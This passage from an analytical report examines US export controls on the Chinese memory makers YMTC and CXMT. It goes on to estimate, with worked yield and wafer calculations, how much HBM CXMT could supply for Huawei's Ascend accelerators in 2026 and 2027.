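An HBM3 stack, for example, has 1,024 data lines, each carrying 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 6,554 gigabits, or 819 gigabytes, per second. The stack measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres. Dividing 819 by 121 gives about 6.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. The package would have to exceed 400 square millimetres to escape control, so its exact size hardly matters. An ordinary DDR5 chip with eight data lines of the same speed would reach only about 0.05 in a 121-square-millimetre package.

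The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It based the limit on bandwidth per unit of area instead of total bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the rule by using many small stacks.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM, and the first two make it mainly in South Korea. The rule covers foreign products made with US technology or in factories that rely on US equipment, so a Korean company needs a US licence to ship HBM from Korea to China. By default, the bureau refuses a licence if the buyer has its headquarters in China and approves one if the buyer and its parent company are based outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

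Some HBM can still enter China legally. The rule does not cover stacks already packaged with a processor, because separate limits on AI processors apply to the combined product. The rule also exempts slower stacks (below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre) that US or allied companies send to packaging plants owned and run by such companies. HBM3 is too fast to qualify for this exemption.

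The HBM rule mainly hurts the Chinese companies that design AI processors, and it may help CXMT. Those companies can no longer buy HBM stacks freely from Korea, so they have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones. But the equipment limits restrict the tools CXMT needs to make such stacks.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Before that, the restrictions generally did not apply to a subsidiary unless it was listed itself. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

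If the rule returns, it will cover companies that YMTC owns at least 50% of. Owning YMTC will not by itself bring CCSH under the rule, because the restrictions pass only from owner to subsidiary. The rule also will not affect CXMT while CXMT stays off the Entity List, because being on the Pentagon's list does not trigger it.

The extension followed trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026. China made matching concessions in November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China suspended those controls for another two months, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports the same for sanctions on another group of companies. None of these measures eases the HBM controls, although China reportedly asked for that in 2025.

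The newest US chip rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does little to change either company's position. The main provisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cover AI processors rather than memory, and they extend to Chinese companies' use of those processors through data centres abroad. The rule could still affect Chinese chip designers' demand for memory.

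### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend US restrictions on chipmaking tools to allied countries, addressing the exemption that leaves Japanese and Dutch equipment makers under their own governments' rules. In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, 고 (2026) expects the bill to burden Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China but also to slow CXMT and YMTC, which could help the Korean companies keep their lead.

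The MATCH Act's prospects were uncertain in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, apparently including the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add three export-control bills. The most important would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced AI processors to China for at least 18 months. It is unclear whether the MATCH Act was still among the three. Five days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the legislation on chipmaking equipment might be delayed until the following year.

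### Tighter controls or faster substitution?

Senator Tom Cotton, among those who want tighter controls, called in November 2026 for CXMT to be shut out of the US market, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*. A ban would reduce CXMT's potential sales but would not deny it any equipment. The Commerce Department's reasoning provides a better argument for restricting equipment. It found in 2024 that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools that depended on US technology, and that China's AI chips relied on imported HBM. Blocking HBM imports achieves less if CXMT can buy the tools to make replacements.

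Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the opposite view in May 2025, calling US export controls a failure and saying they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. He was talking about AI processors and had a commercial interest in selling them to China, but the argument applies to memory too. An unnamed analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) likewise expects foreign restrictions to create openings for Chinese factories, equipment makers and materials suppliers.

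YMTC's experience suggests that the controls both hurt the company and encouraged Chinese substitutes. Chen complained about missing parts in 2023, and by 2025 he was calling for a Chinese supply chain. But China was paying for domestic memory long before the 2022 controls, so they can't be the only cause of substitution, and a factory's willingness to buy Chinese tools does not prove that those tools are as good as foreign ones.

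The stricter rules for YMTC are harder to defend, because AI processors depend more on CXMT's kind of memory. The order in which the rules were made explains the difference better than strategy does, since the bureau listed YMTC two years before it began to control HBM. If the United States aims to limit China's supply of AI memory, it has a stronger case for tightening controls on equipment for CXMT than for denying YMTC anything more.

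### Where each company stood in December 2026

| Measure | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified List | October to December 2022 | Apparently never listed |
| Entity List | Listed since 16 December 2022 | Apparently never listed |
| Equipment limits | Licence needed for all US goods | Licence needed for factories making advanced DRAM; definition widened in January 2025 |
| Help from US persons | Restricted at advanced factories since 12 October 2022 | Same |
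| Section 1260H list | Named in January 2024; probably still listed | Named in January 2025; suing for removal since 28 August 2026 |
| Federal purchases of products with its chips | Ban starts on 23 December 2027 | Same |
| Buying foreign HBM | Licence needed since 31 December 2024 | Same |
| Rule on subsidiaries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | No effect unless CXMT joins the Entity List |
| MATCH Act | Not yet law | Not yet law |

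## How much AI memory can they supply to Chinese accelerators?

So far, YMTC and CXMT can supply very little. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E, but most of it didn't work, and YMTC was still preparing to enter the business. If CXMT expands as analysts expect, it could supply enough HBM for roughly 600,000 to 1.5 million accelerators in 2027. That range is a rough calculation from published estimates and depends mostly on when the expansion starts.

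### Why memory limits accelerator output

Each accelerator needs several stacks of HBM, so a company short of HBM can't finish more accelerators just by getting more processors. In the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that China could make enough processors in 2026 for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

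Most of the HBM in Chinese accelerators has come from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before they lost free access to foreign HBM at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the final month. The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Some foreign HBM has since reached China through third countries, often at several times the normal price.

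The research group Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators that year, using four sources of memory:

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably CXMT's LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), YMTC's sister company | 240,000 |
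| Ascend 950DT | Other foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these accelerators would use Chinese HBM. CXMT may contribute more to Huawei's output through ordinary phone memory, which probably goes into half of the accelerators. Phone memory is slower, and the 950PR, which uses it, moves data to and from memory at half the rate of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing answers.

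The shortage has already raised prices. The Chinese designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) reports that Cambricon's sales then missed expectations as its chip supply tightened.

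### CXMT's record in HBM

The trade press reported in 2024 that CXMT had begun making HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016. CXMT can't have sold much HBM2, because DDR and LPDDR still brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025.

CXMT was late with the next generation, HBM3. According to Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, it had reportedly sent samples to Huawei by October 2025. It had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not placed any orders for mass production. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-chip HBM3 stacks consistently. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3, because customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

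Two months later, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip design company, T-Head, were among those testing it with their processors. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the companies could use it in products as early as 2027 if the tests went well.

In late October, however, Reuters reported that limited production had not yet begun but was due within two months. The two accounts are probably compatible. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes the August work as risk production, a trial run before the manufacturer and its customers have fully approved the product. The October report would then refer to the first stacks made for sale.

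Two unnamed sources told Reuters that CXMT's yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers both a standard version and one with changes meant to raise the yield. Samsung was already selling HBM4, so CXMT was at least one generation behind, even without counting the difference in performance.

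### Why so few stacks work

CXMT first loses chips when it tests them on the finished wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its chips for eight-chip HBM3 stacks pass. They suspect that even CXMT's ordinary DRAM yields less than the 85% to 90% usual for a mature process of the same generation, and HBM chips must meet stricter performance requirements.

HBM chips are also larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts an HBM3 chip at three to four times the size of an ordinary DDR5 chip. If defects fall at random and 85% of ordinary chips work, a chip three times as large would have a yield of about 61% (0.85 cubed), and one four times as large about 52%. For size alone to reduce the yield to 35%, CXMT's ordinary chips would need a yield of only 70% to 77%, so the stricter requirements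 probably explain a good part of the loss.

CXMT and its packaging partners lose more chips when they stack them. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of the eight-chip stacks work. A single fault can ruin a whole stack, including its good chips. If each of eight bonding steps is equally risky, a 70% yield means that about 95.6% of the steps succeed. At that rate, twelve steps would yield only 59%, which helps explain why taller stacks are harder to make.

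Wang and colleagues estimate a chip yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70%, which means CXMT loses more at the chip stage, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Multiplied together, these give an overall yield of about 25%, in the middle of the range that Reuters reported. The match is weaker than it looks because one estimate is for HBM3 and the other for HBM3E, and because the Reuters figure may not include stacking losses. If it covers only the chips, a 70% stacking yield would reduce the overall yield to between 14% and 21%.

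### From wafers to accelerators

CXMT used only about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. They expect that to rise to about 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027.

The chips in an HBM3 stack can't be larger than the stack itself, which is about 11 by 11 millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 520 chips of this size after allowing for waste at the edge, so 500 is a reasonable round number. If CXMT gets only 400 chips per wafer, every result below falls by a fifth.

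The remaining inputs are the size of the stack and the number of stacks in each accelerator. Eight chips of 24 gigabits each make a 24-gigabyte stack, as Tom's Hardware explains, and Epoch AI gives four such stacks for the 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT. One month's wafers at the rate expected for the end of 2026 would therefore supply:

30,000 wafers × 500 chips × 35% ÷ 8 chips per stack × 70% ÷ 4 stacks ≈ 115,000 accelerators

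The 30,000 wafers carry 15 million chips, of which 5.25 million work. These make about 656,000 stacks, of which about 459,000 work. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the month's output would supply about 57,000 of them, half as many as for an accelerator that needs four.

The next table repeats the calculation for other yields. Its last column covers accelerators finished in 2026, for all of CXMT's customers.

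| Overall yield | Basis | One month at 30,000 wafers | Finished in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% of chips and 70% of stacks work | 66,000 | 243,000 |
| 20% | Low end of the reported range | 94,000 | 347,000 |
| 24.5% | SemiAnalysis's estimate | 115,000 | 425,000 |
| 30% | High end of the reported range | 141,000 | 520,000 |
| 70% | SK Hynix's reported yield | 328,000 | 1,214,000 |

The annual figures are much less than twelve times the monthly ones because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the accelerator, so only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 count towards 2026. That is about 111,000 wafers if CXMT started 5,000 a month until the new year and then increased the number steadily.

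Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. If CXMT made enough HBM for 425,000 accelerators, Huawei would therefore get enough for about 360,000, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. If a fifth of the accelerators fail in final packaging, the rate Epoch AI uses for Huawei's earlier chips, the figure falls to about 290,000. An overall memory yield of 20% instead of 24.5% would explain the rest of the difference.

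Because both calculations take their wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, their agreement supports only the arithmetic. The wafer numbers now look too high for 2026. HBM3 did not reach mass production on schedule, and wafers that CXMT started in November or December won't become finished accelerators until the spring of 2027. Unless CXMT secretly makes the HBM that Huawei sells under its own name, Chinese HBM probably supplied far fewer than 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

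### Ordinary DRAM or HBM?

CXMT's managers have a good commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a much higher margin. HBM would have to sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and CXMT's poor yields push the break-even price higher. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT sold almost nothing but ordinary DRAM and had an operating margin of about 70%.

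The central government wants Chinese AI processors to replace Nvidia's, and those processors need HBM. Because CXMT has state shareholders, that aim has some influence on the company, and Wang and colleagues include government pressure in their forecast. The 30,000 wafers a month they expect at the end of 2026 would be about 9% of CXMT's total capacity, which they forecast at 350,000. Citrini Research gives the same figure for total capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

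CXMT's prospectus gives little sign of a rush into HBM. It assigns RMB 20.5bn to production lines and DRAM technology and RMB 9bn to longer-term research, but Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't mention HBM. The omission may partly reflect caution, since CXMT is trying to stay off the US Entity List and has little reason to advertise work on AI memory. The upgraded lines could also make HBM chips later. After its share offering, CXMT can afford to expand HBM production, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

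Chinese designers are short of HBM and pay well above normal prices for foreign stacks, so CXMT may be able to charge a lot for its own. A fall in ordinary DRAM prices would also make HBM more attractive to produce. For now, CXMT can easily justify a small HBM line that lets its engineers learn, but producing 55,000 wafers a month would make commercial sense only if yields improved a lot or the state made up the difference.

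### What YMTC could add

YMTC is moving into DRAM, but there is little evidence of how far it has got. About half the capacity of its new plant is reportedly for DRAM, and it has sent out LPDDR samples, according to *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), from the technology blog Borecraft. The US licence rules would also make its DRAM lines harder to equip.

YMTC's most useful contribution may be hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two pieces of silicon directly instead of with small bumps of solder. This allows much closer connections and a thinner stack. YMTC already uses the method in large volumes to attach flash memory cells to their control circuits. Epoch AI found that US export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines.

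That experience doesn't transfer easily to HBM, because YMTC bonds whole wafers, including the bad chips. This is tolerable for flash, but if CXMT bonded eight whole wafers on which 35% of the chips worked, only about 0.02% of the stacks would contain eight good chips. CXMT would instead have to cut up the wafers, test the chips and bond only the good ones, which requires different machines and much more handling.

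XMC has been working on HBM with this technology. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC bought enough equipment to process about 3,000 wafers a month. At CXMT's estimated yields, that would supply about 11,500 accelerators a month, though XMC's actual output and yields are unclear. YMTC was also working with CXMT on HBM, according to trade reports in 2025. The Chinese government is now pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two smaller companies, JHICC and Swaysure, according to Citrini research that Tom's Hardware describes. Sharing the technology could add suppliers, but it would also help CXMT's future competitors.

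YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory in the solid-state drives that AI data centres use to hold training data and saved copies of models. It had 14% of worldwide NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, according to figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026), though that share includes flash for phones and computers. Flash is too slow to replace HBM, since a fast drive delivers about 14 gigabytes a second, compared with 819 for a single HBM3 stack.

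### Huawei's own-brand HBM

In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950PR would use Huawei's own HBM, with bandwidth of up to 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Huawei was shipping its own-brand HBM by November 2026, but Downing notes that it had not named the manufacturer.

Some of this memory may not be standard HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The faster 950DT is more likely to use HBM. Its bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, or 1 terabyte a second for each of its four stacks. Four stacks of standard HBM3 would provide only about 3.3 terabytes a second, so if CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, the 950DT needs either a better version or a special design. For this reason, Wang and colleagues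 expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard.

CXMT is the most likely supplier of Huawei's HBM, given its size and the HBM3 samples it sent to Huawei in 2025. XMC or one of the smaller DRAM makers could also be involved, and Huawei may use several suppliers. Until Huawei names them, adding its HBM to CXMT's when estimating China's total supply risks counting the same stacks twice.

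### Where the forecasts for 2027 differ

CXMT plans to expand HBM3E production in 2027, according to The Information, but forecasters disagree about how much capacity it will devote to HBM and how soon. Borecraft reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, with mass production due by the end of 2026. That wafer figure is twice SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with later reports of limited HBM3E production.

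Forecasts that use the same wafer figures can still differ because of their timing assumptions. Every row of the following table uses SemiAnalysis's figure of 55,000 wafers a month for the end of 2027, with 500 chips per wafer and a chip yield of 35%. All rows except the first allow five months from wafer to accelerator.

| Assumption | Wafers that count towards 2027 | Accelerators, all customers |
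|---|---|---|
| 55,000 wafers a month all year, with no delay | 660,000 | 2.5 million |
| Steady rise from 30,000 at the end of 2026 | 385,000 | 1.5 million |
| Same rise, but with twelve-chip stacks | 385,000 | 0.8 million |
| Steady rise from only 5,000 at the end of 2026 | 162,000 | 0.6 million |

The first row shows the result of mistaking a year-end capacity rate for an annual average. The third row is for the 144-gigabyte 950DT, which needs twelve chips instead of eight in each of its four stacks, and uses the 59% stacking yield calculated above. The last row best fits the autumn 2026 reports, but even to reach that level, CXMT would have to raise its HBM capacity elevenfold in a year.

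Yield could raise or lower these totals substantially. With the steady rise from 30,000 wafers, an overall yield of 14% would provide enough HBM for about 840,000 accelerators, and 30% would provide enough for about 1.8 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 as other Chinese designers expand. It estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the company's total computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.
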